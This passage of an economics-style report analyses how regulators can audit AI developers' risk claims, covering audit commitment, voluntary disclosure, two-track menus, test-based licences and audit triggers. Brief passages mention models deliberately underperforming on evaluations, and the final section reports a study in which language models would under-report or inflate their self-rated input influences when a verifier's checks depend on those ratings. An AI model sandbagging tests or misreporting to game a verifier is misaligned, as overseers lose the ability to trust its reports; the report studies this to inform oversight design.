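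A statute can fix the audit rate. It should set the rate as a percentage of low-risk claims, because a fixed number of audits would cover a smaller share of them as more developers claim low risk. Illinois law already requires annual audits. In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, the law similarly binds the regulator to random audits. Deterring false reports becomes more expensive as the regulator permits more of the risky activity, so the regulator should charge more for that activity when audits cost more.

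But a quota fixes the number of audits and leaves their quality to the auditor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers India's data protection rules, which require an independent audit of significant data-holding organizations every year. If the auditor inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, the chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three years. The book concludes that the annual cycle matters less than what each audit detects. The three-year figure is too high for AI, because a model whose fault the auditor missed this year may be gone by the next. If an audit exposed only 32% of false low-risk claims, the regulator in the example would have to audit 62.5% of low-risk claims to deter lying, and a 20% quota would achieve very little.

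An earmarked budget works because a regulator that can't spend the money on anything else gives up nothing by auditing a claim that is probably true. The budget has to pay for audits held in reserve as well as the 14 normally carried out. Paying for 21 audits per 100 developers would cost 42 million dollars, which is 14 million more than the committed rule needs when everyone is honest, but far below the 147 million lost without commitment. The money must be restricted to audits, though. Graetz and colleagues noted in 1986 that the US tax authority could move resources between audits and its other activities. That flexibility helps an agency that is short of auditors, but it also lets an agency drop audits that have stopped finding anything.

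The legislature could instead assign the audits to someone who has an incentive to carry them out. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), a buyer of AI services commits in advance to its payments but not to its inspections. Random inspection is credible there only if the payments make the buyer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, apply a related idea to government. Their government can commit only to totals, because the public can't verify how it divides its audits among taxpayers. Committing to those totals isn't enough if the government controls the audits itself, but it can do as well as a government with full commitment if it delegates them to a manager whose pay depends on the same totals.

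For AI, an agency might receive slightly more than 2 for each low-risk claim it audits, up to 21% of them, so that it gains from every audit whether or not the claim is true. The commitment problem then shifts to the legislature, which must keep the pay scheme unchanged even after audits stop finding false claims. The agency must also stay independent, and Agarwal and colleagues mention the familiar danger that supervisors collude with the organizations they oversee.

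A bonus for each lie caught would be easier to defend, but it brings back the mixed equilibrium with a different B. If a catch were worth 200 to the agency, 2.4% of high-risk developers would still lie, because nobody would earn a bonus if they were all honest. Di Porto and colleagues explain that inspectors on such bonuses drift away from the reports that a deterrent rule needs them to check, because those reports are honest. They could not reject the hypothesis that INPS inspectors try to catch as many cheaters as possible. They also doubt that pay linked to totals would motivate a large staff, in which no single inspector affects the total. Paying per audit instead rewards quick, shallow checks. Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2015), in *Optimal Performance Reward, Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, find that when nobody can observe inspectors' effort, the best pay does depend on the evasion they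 discover. An AI audit agency probably needs both kinds of bonus, with most of the money tied to completed audits and a second team repeating a few of them.

Reputation can give the regulator a reason to keep its word without a new law. If it skips its audits in one round, it saves 28 million dollars. If developers then stop believing it and play moves to the mixed equilibrium, it loses an extra 119 million in every later round. The regulator therefore does better by keeping its word as long as it gives each round at least a fifth of the weight of the one before. Most regulators should meet this condition, though one whose head expects to leave within the year might not.

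Developers can punish a regulator for breaking its promise to audit only if they notice, and when developers are honest, there are no convictions to show that audits are happening. Noticing is easier when there are few firms. A company with ten models, seven of them truthfully declared low-risk, has a 21% chance of escaping audit in one round by chance, but less than a 1% chance of escaping three rounds in a row, so it would soon suspect that audits had stopped. Publishing the number of completed audits would let everyone check sooner. There is little research on whether an AI regulator could build a reputation for keeping its promise. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) follows one regulator and one firm through many reporting cycles, and the firm chooses when and how far to drift out of compliance. However, the paper assumes that the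 auditor keeps to its policy.

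## What can a regulator infer from a claim, or from silence?

The audit rules described so far apply when every developer must declare its model either high-risk or low-risk. Without such a requirement, a developer can publish only its good test results, describe its model in noncommittal terms, or skip a test whose result it might not like. Whether a regulator should audit silent developers depends on why they are silent.

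### Three developers with test results

Suppose three developers have each tested a model and scored its safety between 0 and 1. A's model scored 0.9, B's scored 0.6 and C's scored 0.3. The regulator knows the three scores but not which developer got which, and it demands fewer safeguards the safer it thinks a model is. Developers can show their results or keep quiet, but they can't fake them.

If all three developers stay silent, the regulator rates each of them at the average, 0.6. A does better by disclosing its 0.9. The other two then average 0.45, so B does better by disclosing its 0.6. Only C is still silent, and the regulator can infer that it scored 0.3. Economists call this argument *unraveling*. Because the regulator treats silence as a sign of a low score, every developer except the worst discloses.

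Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A seller who says that a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. Under these assumptions, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman tries to influence a buyer or a regulated firm tries to influence its regulator. Applied to developers, his proof is that no developer accepts a rating below its true score, because it can always show the score. The regulator's ratings are right on average, so if no rating is too low, none can be too high.

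A regulator that relied on this argument would never audit developers that stay silent. It would use all its audits to check that the results it receives are genuine, since A gains nothing from showing 0.9 if C can make up the same number.

Unraveling can still occur with some selective reporting. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, say 10 test results out of 40. The seller reports the best 10, and the buyer infers that none of the other 30 is better than the worst of those 10. The buyer can infer this only if it knows that there were 40 results. If scores were pure luck, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of nine runs would average 0.9, and a developer that reported it without mentioning the other eight would look as safe as A. Milgrom notes that his main result requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know,"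 but he does not explore what happens when the buyer can't.

### Silence that saves money or protects secrets

Disclosure may cost something. A developer might have to pay an outside firm to confirm its results, or the results might show competitors how it trains its models. Verrecchia analyzed such costs in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simplified version. If disclosure costs c, a developer discloses only when its score is at least T, where

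T − c = the average of all scores below T.

The right-hand side is the rating the regulator gives a silent developer. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score below T is T/2, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs a developer as much as losing 0.1 of its safety rating, developers scoring below 0.2 stay silent and the regulator rates them at 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

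In the running example, if a model counts as high-risk when it scores below 0.3, then 30% of models are high-risk. With a cost of 0.1, every silent developer's model scores below 0.2, so the regulator knows that all of these models are high-risk without auditing any. Auditing a silent developer would change the regulator's estimate of its model's safety by at most 0.1.

The regulator would do better to make disclosure easier, for instance by accepting results in confidence. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar framework, in which only governments would see how a developer trains its models, while other participating developers would see information about risks and safeguards.

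### Silence when there may be nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the model Smith presents, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, because a manager with no news can't prove it.

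Take 100 developers whose models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sixty have tested their models and 40 haven't, but the regulator can't tell which. Suppose it starts by rating silent developers at 0.5. The 30 developers with results below 0.5 then stay silent along with the 40 that have none, and the average among these 70 is 0.39. Developers with results between 0.39 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing. After that almost nobody moves, because the 40 untested models keep the average up. The process stops at the cut-off T where a developer gets the same rating whether it discloses or not. If u is the share of developers without results,

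T = [u × 0.5 + (1 − u) × T × T/2] / [u + (1 − u) × T].

With u = 0.4, T is about 0.39. About 23 developers withhold results and 40 have none, so about 37% of the 63 silent developers are withholding.

For evenly spread scores, the equation has a simple solution: T = √u / (1 + √u), and the share of silent developers that are withholding is 1 − √u. This tells the regulator how often an audit of a silent developer would find something. Suppose such an audit is a search of the developer's records, at the usual cost of 2 million dollars:

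| Developers with results | Cut-off | Silent developers per 100 | Share of them withholding | Audit cost per withheld result found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 89 | 11% | 18.9 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 63 | 37% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32 | 68% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10 | 90% | 2.2 |

Auditing developers that report no test results is a poor use of money when few developers run tests and a good one when nearly all do. The regulator should also look harder at developers that are silent about a standard test than at those that are silent about a new one.

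In the 60% case, 18 of the 63 silent developers have results showing that their model is high-risk. If finding a high-risk model is worth 40, as in the earlier calculation of when auditing pays, each search is worth 11.4 on average and costs 2. The regulator would want to make these searches even if it had not committed to them, at least until they had led most developers to disclose their results. A search of records misses another 12 high-risk models that nobody has tested. An audit that tested the model itself would find those too, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 7.6 more for it than for a search.

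A much lighter audit, which checks only whether a developer has test results, can also help. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) studies investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has information. The more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds. Suppose the regulator found out half the time whether a silent developer had results. Whenever it found that results existed, it would assume they were bad. The cut-off in the 60% case would then fall from 0.39 to about 0.26. Invoices from testing firms or logs of computer use might be enough to show that a test took place.

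Fines for withholding results work like fines for lying, so in the running example the regulator needs to audit 20% of silent developers. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) seems to contradict this, finding that sellers often disclose less when the damages for withholding rise. The published version (Dye, 2017) finds the same when the chance of getting caught rises.

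This happens because the damages go to the buyers. Buyers who expect compensation if a seller misled them will pay more for an asset that comes without information, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state doesn't have this effect. Dye also assumes that damages are proportional to the overpayment and small enough that a seller still expects to gain by withholding information. In the running example, a developer saves 20 by skipping the safeguards. If caught, it pays a penalty of 80 and must also pay for the safeguards, so Dye's assumption holds only if the audit rate is below 20%. His result therefore applies to penalties that fail the deterrence condition.

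These models probably overstate how much firms hide. Smith reports that managers often disclose bad news, more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. Silence can also come from developers with good news. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that when the audience has information of its own, mediocre senders gain the most from announcing good news, so a strong sender may keep quiet to avoid looking too eager. Harbaugh and To tested this by looking at which academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses. A leading AI developer might leave out a routine safety result for the same reason. This is an argument for treating silence as grounds for an audit rather than as proof of danger.

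### Choosing not to test

The analysis so far treats the share of developers with results as fixed, but developers decide whether to run tests. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that sellers will test and disclose the results if they are free to keep quiet, but may choose not to test if the law requires them to disclose.

Letting developers hide bad results encourages them to test, as the example of the 100 developers shows. If the law requires every developer with results to disclose them, the regulator knows that a silent developer hasn't tested and rates it at 0.5. A developer that tests can also expect an average rating of 0.5, so it has no reason to pay for the test. If disclosure is voluntary, an untested developer is rated at only 0.39, while one that tests can disclose a good result and hide a bad one, which gives it an average rating of 0.58.

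In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) argues that voluntary disclosure encourages too much testing, and he favours making sellers disclose. Polinsky and Shavell later compared voluntary and mandatory disclosure for dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Shavell distinguishes information that can raise an item's value from mere foreknowledge, which tells people sooner what they would have learned anyway. Safety tests on AI models can provide more than foreknowledge, because a developer that finds a danger can add safeguards. But much of the benefit goes to people who are not the developer's customers, so the developer may test too little under either disclosure rule.

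Developers can also guess some results before testing, as when a company whose model writes excellent code predicts how it would do on a hacking test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. Under a duty to disclose, the developers that expect the worst results have the most reason not to test, so a regulator that understood this would rate untested models below average.

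In the running example, what a developer loses by not testing depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a test costs 1 and always gives the right answer. A developer that tests and reports honestly pays 7 on average: 1 for the test, plus a 30% chance of having to install safeguards that cost 20. One that declares low risk without testing pays only if the regulator audits it. An audit that finds a high-risk model always leads to safeguards, but the penalty of 80 depends on the law:

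| The law penalizes | Average cost to an untested developer if audited | Audit rate that makes testing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the developer knew were false | 6 | None |
| All false claims | 30 | 23% |
| All claims without a test behind them | 86 | 8% |

The first rule cannot make developers test, because an untested developer would pay less than the 7 that testing costs even if the regulator audited every low-risk claim. The second rule can, but it needs an audit rate slightly above the 20% that keeps informed developers honest. Under the third rule, a 20% rate is more than enough for both purposes.

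The third rule is also easier to enforce, because an auditor need only ask for the test report. But it is harsh on the 70% of untested developers whose models turn out to be low-risk, because they would pay 80 for not having a report. At a 20% audit rate, a penalty of 29 would be enough to deter unsupported claims, and the regulator could reserve the penalty of 80 for lies.

A direct duty to test also raises the share of developers with results, which makes it harder for those hiding bad results to pass as untested. If compliance rose from 60% to 99%, the cut-off would fall from 0.39 to 0.09, even if the law let developers withhold their results. A duty to test could thus achieve much of what a duty to disclose would, though the regulator might still need the results themselves to act on them.

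The law also has to specify which test, because a developer that may choose its own can pick an easy one to meet a duty to test or a demand to support its claims. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

### Claims too vague to check

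Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can check where the doctor trained, but nobody can check "best" without knowing what it means. An AI developer makes the same kind of claim when it says its model "poses no significant risk" of helping a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor could more easily check a claim that novices using the model completed no more steps of a specified laboratory task than novices using a search engine.

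The unraveling argument still works for vague claims as long as they have a clear limit. If a developer reports that its model solved between 10% and 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a sceptical regulator assumes 60%. But the regulator can't do this with "no significant risk", because it doesn't know the worst result that the developer would describe that way.

Vague wording also lowers the *detection probability*, the chance that an audit of a false claim finds it to be false. If that chance were 15% in the running example, even auditing every claim would not deter lying. The claim "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is even harder to refute, because a developer that never looked could truthfully make it.

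One remedy is to treat a vague claim as silence. Grossman argues that if checking is free, buyers will ignore any statement that the seller won't guarantee. A regulator could let each developer either sign a precise version of its claim, with a penalty if it is false, or be audited at the same rate as silent developers. It could also ask for the code and data behind precise claims to make them easier to check. Kolt and colleagues include both among the documents that developers would provide.

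Grossman also discusses quality that nobody can measure directly. A car buyer can't easily verify how well a car was built but can see when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a claim about workmanship. A developer could promise to pay a fixed sum whenever an outsider gets past a particular safeguard. The regulator would learn little about catastrophic risks from such a promise, because the first failure could be the disaster and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

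### Stating the assumptions behind a test

Even a precise claim can mislead if the test behind it was a poor measure of the danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. It describes how developers usually evaluate a finished model. They list ways the model could cause harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails at these tasks, they conclude that it is probably safe to release.

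That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The developer must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. A model that fails the substitute tasks must be unable to do the real ones. And the testers must have found everything the model can do, though they may miss some abilities if their methods are weak or the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart add seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough in the growth of computing power for developers to stop before models become dangerous.

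Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the developer's reasons for believing each assumption. The developer would also publish those reasons, unless doing so would be dangerous, for example by showing criminals a new method of attack. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, since testers can work with experts who know what criminals are capable of. They see no clear way to justify several of the assumptions about AI systems that act on their own, because such systems might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered.

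A list of this kind would help a regulator choose its audits. An auditor can check a claim like "our testers used the same tools as a skilled attacker" against records and interviews, which is harder to do with "the model cannot help with a cyberattack." The list also makes omissions easier to interpret, because a regulator that knows the three standard assumptions will notice when a developer defends only two. Developers might learn to write plausible justifications without changing their tests, however, and Barnett and Thiergart did not test the scheme on a real evaluation.

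Barnett and Thiergart would also stop development of a high-risk system unless reviewers judged that its assumptions very probably held. They believe that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so this rule would halt some development. It would also give developers much more to gain from a false justification. If a halt cost a developer $1 billion and the penalty stayed at $80 million, the regulator would have to check 93% of justifications to deter false ones. A regulator with few auditors could instead respond to a weak justification by auditing the model more often, which would give developers less reason to hide the weakness.

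## Can a choice of regulatory terms make developers reveal their risk?

A regulator can also learn about developers by offering them a choice of rules, a method called screening. Car insurers do this when they charge less to drivers who agree to pay the first part of any repair bill. The offer appeals mostly to careful drivers because they don't expect many repairs.

Fryer applies the same idea to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026. According to *WSJ Opinion*, an online summary of the article, he would let each company choose between two tracks. Track A has light duties but gives a certified auditor full access to the company. Track B requires no transparency but imposes strict liability, so the company pays for any harm its model causes, even if the company was careful. A risky company would avoid track A because it fears the auditor, so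 choosing track B would reveal its risk.

### When the two tracks separate developers

Let k be what an auditor's access costs a developer in staff time and exposed trade secrets, and let d be the chance that the auditor exposes a high-risk model on track A. Exposure costs the developer 100, as in the running example. Track B costs a low-risk developer S on average and a high-risk developer R. Low-risk developers choose track A if

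k ≤ S,

and high-risk developers choose track B if

R ≤ k + d × 100.

Suppose access costs 3, a low-risk model causes 5 in harm on average, and a high-risk model causes 40 unless its developer spends 20 on safeguards, which prevent all the harm. On track B, the high-risk developer would rather pay for the safeguards than for the harm, so R is 20.

| Developer's model | Cost of track A | Cost of track B |
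|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 3 | 5 |
| High-risk | 3 + 100d | 20 |

The first condition holds, and the second holds if d is at least 17%. Both tracks cost a safe developer less than a risky one, so the menu works only if being risky adds more to a developer's costs on track A than on track B. This requires d × 100 to be at least R − S, which is 15 here. The menu can fail even with an excellent auditor if access is too expensive. If access cost 6, low-risk developers would choose track B too, and the regulator would learn nothing from the choice.

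The menu still requires audits, because choosing track A amounts to making a low-risk claim. The cost of access deters false claims as the deposit discussed earlier does, except that developers don't get it back. The regulator needs about 12 audits per 100 developers instead of 14, which saves it 4 million dollars, but access costs the 70 low-risk developers 210 million. The menu's advantage is that developers on track B choose their own precautions. A developer that knows how to prevent the same harm for 12 million dollars will do so, and the regulator doesn't have to work out which safeguards suit which model.

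### Developers that can't pay or don't know

That advantage depends on developers paying for the harm they cause. Suppose the average harm of 40 million dollars comes from a 1% chance of a 4-billion-dollar accident, and the average harm of 5 million from a 1-in-800 chance of the same accident. A start-up with 500 million to lose expects to pay 5 million if its model is high-risk and 0.6 million if it is low-risk. Both kinds of start-up choose track B, and the high-risk ones skip the safeguards. Liability makes a developer install safeguards only if it has at least 2 billion to lose, and a low-risk developer prefers track A only if it has at least 2.4 billion to lose.

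Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause. A legislature could require developers on track B to buy insurance, but insurers would then face the same problem as the regulator, because they would need to know how risky each model was. Insurers may also be unwilling to provide this cover. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

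Large companies can also escape liability if the harm is rare and large enough. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing 400 billion dollars amounts to 40 million dollars of expected harm. A company worth 100 billion can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only 10 million, and it would skip safeguards costing 20 million. For catastrophic risks, the regulator would therefore have to prescribe the safeguards on track B, and choosing track B would then amount to declaring high risk.

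Fryer's scheme also assumes that developers know whether they are high-risk, and the summary mentions start-ups still learning about their own systems as an open problem. Suppose a developer thinks its untested model has a 30% chance of being high-risk. With d at 20%, track A costs it 9 on average, while track B costs 15.5 without safeguards and 20 with them. It chooses track A, so some developers on that track have high-risk models without knowing it. If d rose to 21%, the developer would pay 1 for a test first, much as a slightly higher audit rate led to testing in the earlier example.

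A developer that is confident its risk is low is harder to persuade to test. If it puts the chance of high risk at only 1%, track A costs it 3.2 without a test and 4.2 with one, and no audit rate would make the test worthwhile. The regulator could get such developers to test by admitting them to track A only if they submit results. It would still have to monitor them afterwards, since a developer could change its model after the audit.

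### Discounts for owning up

A simpler menu offers a lower penalty to anyone who admits to a violation. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) showed that this discount need not weaken deterrence. Suppose an authority has a 20% chance of examining each person and fines the offenders it finds 100. Offenders who stay silent expect to pay 20 on average, so they are willing to confess if the fine for confessing is 20. Just as many people commit the offence as before, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. Malik (1993) analyzed self-reporting independently.

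The running example already includes this saving, because the regulator does not audit high-risk declarations. With several levels of harm, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives the same audit rates as the earlier example with three levels of risk.

Confession also benefits people who dislike risk, since they would rather pay 20 for certain than face a 20% chance of paying 100. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that firms that hide a violation clean up only if the authority catches them. If all 30 high-risk developers lied and the regulator audited 20% of low-risk claims, only 6 would install safeguards, compared with all 30 if the terms made honesty the better choice for them.

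Kaplow and Shavell also consider examinations that sometimes find an offence where there was none. When every offender confesses, anyone the authority punishes for a false report must be innocent. An AI regulator whose audits sometimes mistook a safe model for a dangerous one would face the same problem. It would most need a good appeals process when its audit rule led every developer with a dangerous model to report the danger.

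Suppose a legislature offers a bigger discount by cutting the cost of declaring high risk from 20 to 15, but keeps the total loss for a developer caught lying at 100. The audit rate needed falls from 20% to 15%, and the number of audits per 100 developers falls from 14 to 10.5, which saves the regulator 7 million dollars.

The cost of this saving depends on how the legislature makes declaring cheaper. If it requires 5 million less in safeguards per model and protection falls in proportion, each of the 30 high-risk models does 10 million more harm, or 300 million in total. Developers save 150 million and audits cost 7 million less, so society is 143 million worse off. The discount would benefit society only if the safeguards it removed prevented less than 5.2 million of harm per model. If the state subsidizes the safeguards instead, it spends 150 million to save 7 million on audits. The best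 discount removes a burden that protects nobody, such as slow paperwork.

Any of these discounts makes it cheaper to have a high-risk model. A developer that expects to earn an extra 17 by making its model more capable, and therefore high-risk, would not do so if declaring costs 20, but would if it costs 15. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the best penalty for those who confess is somewhat lower than the harm they do, because deterring more people means examining more people. That justifies accepting some loss of deterrence, but a saving of 7 million dollars justifies only a small loss.

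Discounts make more sense for past breaches. If a developer admits skipping a required test last year, a lower fine doesn't remove any safeguard from its current model, though it may make the developer less careful next time. The discount has to be larger for poorer developers. At an audit rate of 20%, a start-up that can lose only 30 will confess only if confessing costs it 6 or less.

### Licences that depend on test results

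Under the schemes described so far, a regulator can penalize a false claim only after catching it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, by Singh and colleagues, instead proposes a scheme in which developers bet on their own test results. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps the price the developer may charge, and the cap depends on how its model performs in tests.

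For example, suppose the fee is 15 and one licence is worth 40 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A developer whose model has a 50% chance of passing expects to earn 20, so it enters. A developer whose model has a 25% chance expects to earn only 10, so it stays out. The regulator doesn't need to know either developer's chance.

The ideal menu has a profitable licence for every developer that complies with the law and for no other developer. Each model has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that the ideal menu exists if and only if the set of distributions that break the law is convex and closed.

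A set is convex if blending any two of its members, in any proportions, gives another member. Convexity matters here because a licence's average value for a blend is the average of its values for the parts. If two models would each lose money on a licence, a service that sends half its queries to each would lose money too. No licence can therefore be profitable for the blend but loss-making for both parts. If the law counts the blend as compliant and both parts as non-compliant, the regulator has to turn away a compliant developer or let in a non-compliant one.

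A set is closed if it includes its own boundary. Suppose the law fails models that score below 75% but passes those that score exactly 75%. Developers whose models score 74.9% or 74.99% must not expect to profit from any licence. Since the average value of a licence changes smoothly with the score, a developer whose model scores exactly 75% can't expect to profit either. The law therefore has to fail models that score exactly 75% too.

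A checklist can break the first condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of dangerous hacking requests, and the regulator tests it with requests drawn equally from the two fields. Model X refuses every biology request but only 60% of hacking requests, and model Y does the reverse, so both fail. A service that picks X or Y at random for each request passes, because it refuses 80% in each field. Its test results look the same as those of a single model that refuses 80% in each field, so any licence that would be profitable for that model would also be profitable for at least one of X and Y. Other checklists tend to have the same weakness, because there are several ways to fail and a random mix of two models that fail in different ways may pass.

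The regulator could treat every blend of failing models as a failure, but it would then reject the single model that refuses 80% of requests in both fields. For some dangers, the blend deserves to fail anyway, since a criminal whom X refuses can keep asking until Y answers. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a weighted average, such as an overall refusal rate above 85%. That restores convexity, but a model that refuses all biology requests and only 72% of hacking requests would pass. The regulator can't defend passing that model if weakness in one field is enough to cause a disaster.

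In one simulation, Singh and colleagues had a developer mix three banned distributions. A regulator that checked the evidence against each of the three separately gave the developer a profitable licence, while one that also ruled out mixtures of them did not. In an experiment with real images, they tested models that distinguished land birds from water birds. One model often relied on the background instead of the bird, and its developer never recovered the fee of 15. A model trained to avoid that shortcut earned its developer a licence worth the maximum of 250. These classifiers are much simpler than the models at the centre of AI safety law. The scheme also relies on developers knowing how well their models will do, and on the models behaving the same way in tests as in use. It does not physically stop a developer that misjudges its chances from releasing a dangerous model.

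### Rewarding the safest or testing first

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers compete on safety. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model comply and submits it to the regulator, which rejects any model below a minimum standard. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers have spent their money too.

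With only a minimum standard, developers would spend just enough to meet it. The premium gives them a reason to spend more. Suppose meeting the standard costs 20 and the value developers place on the premium is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Under the bidding formula, a developer that values the premium at 10 spends 25, and one that values it at 4 spends 20.8. In simulations, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. The simulated developers followed the formula, so these gains may not hold if real developers bid differently.

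The auction doesn't help a regulator save on audits, because Bornstein and colleagues have the regulator evaluate every model submitted. That would cost 200 million dollars per 100 developers in the running example. If the regulator relied on developers' own safety scores instead, the premium would give developers a new reason to exaggerate those scores. A developer's spending shows how much it wants the premium, but a company may badly want a tax credit for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its model is.

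In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, the hidden information is instead the developer's optimism. Neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm an algorithm will do, but the developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe by how much. Making the developer pay for harm afterwards works if the two agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer underestimates what it will have to pay. In the running example, a developer that expected its model to do 10 of harm instead of 40 would not spend 20 on safeguards, even if it could pay for any damage.

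The regulator could charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. In the model, developers also suffer some of the harm, and optimists give this too little weight, so their tax has to be higher. If the regulator based the tax on developers' stated beliefs, they would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax, whereas developers usually have a reason to understate the danger.

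Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better not to try to make developers reveal their risk. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it limits the first release to a small number of users and uses the results to decide whether the developer may sell the model to everyone or must withdraw it. In their model, this policy gives the best possible outcome whatever the developer believes. They state that testing is "not used to screen developer types" but produces information that nobody had before. As an example of a developer choosing such a limited trial for itself, they cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

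Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles define the best outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that was too pessimistic would hold back useful products and count that as success. Their result also depends on how they set up the model. In the January 2024 revision of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), they concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself. They favoured combining tests with liability, which came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers had limited liability. In the 2026 version, they find that testing followed by approval still works when liability is limited, but they check this only where developers and regulators agree about the risk.

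The two-stage policy also works only if the developer can undo the release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the regulator can't have the model withdrawn after a bad trial. It has to approve or forbid the release using what it knows beforehand, much of which comes from the developer.

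## How do developers respond once they know what triggers an audit?

A regulator that reads reports before deciding which to audit can lose the benefit of doing so by auditing the wrong ones. Suppose it audits only the developers that declare high risk, since their models seem to need the most attention. If undergoing an audit costs the developer 3, as in the two-track example, honestly declaring a high-risk model now costs 23, while falsely declaring it low-risk costs nothing. All 30 developers with high-risk models will declare low risk, so every model will look safe in the filings and the regulator will have nobody to audit.

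### When honesty attracts the auditor

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this error in language models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a rating, a verifier replaces that part of the input several times and counts how often the answer changes. If it changes in two of three trials, the measured influence is 0.67. The model's penalty is the square of the gap between its rating and the measurement, so a rating of 0.5 would result in a penalty of about 0.03.

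Honest ratings do best under this scoring rule as long as the verifier chooses what to check without looking at the ratings. If an input changes the answer half the time, three trials can't come out at exactly half, so even an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average (0.5 × 0.5 / 3) to measurement noise. A rating of 0.2 loses the same 0.083 plus 0.09, the square of its error. The loss from noise is the same for every rating, so the model can't reduce it by giving a dishonest one.

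That changes if the verifier uses the ratings to decide what to check. Each check takes several queries, so a verifier with a limited number of queries might concentrate on the inputs that the model rates as important. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, an input rated 0 is never checked and loses nothing, whereas an honest rating of 0.5 sometimes loses 0.083. Under-reporting therefore reduces the expected loss whenever the checks are noisy.

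Rewarding the model for reporting influence creates the opposite problem. Suppose it receives a bonus of 0.25 whenever the verifier checks an input that it rated above zero. If it gives a rating of 0.3 to an input with no influence, it loses 0.09 but gains 0.25. For such an input, any rating above zero and below 0.5 earns more than it loses.

Zhang and colleagues measured these influences in five models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The questions covered social bias, school mathematics, reading across several documents and common-sense reasoning. They then calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would report:

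| How the verifier chooses what to check | Truthful ratings | Falsely rated zero | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion to the ratings, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Without regard to the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The figure 63.1% appears twice, probably because that share of the inputs had no influence. If so, the agent in the first row was truthful only about inputs that didn't matter and hid the rest. A mixed rule, which reserved 10% of checks for inputs chosen regardless of the ratings, brought truthful reporting back to about 98%.

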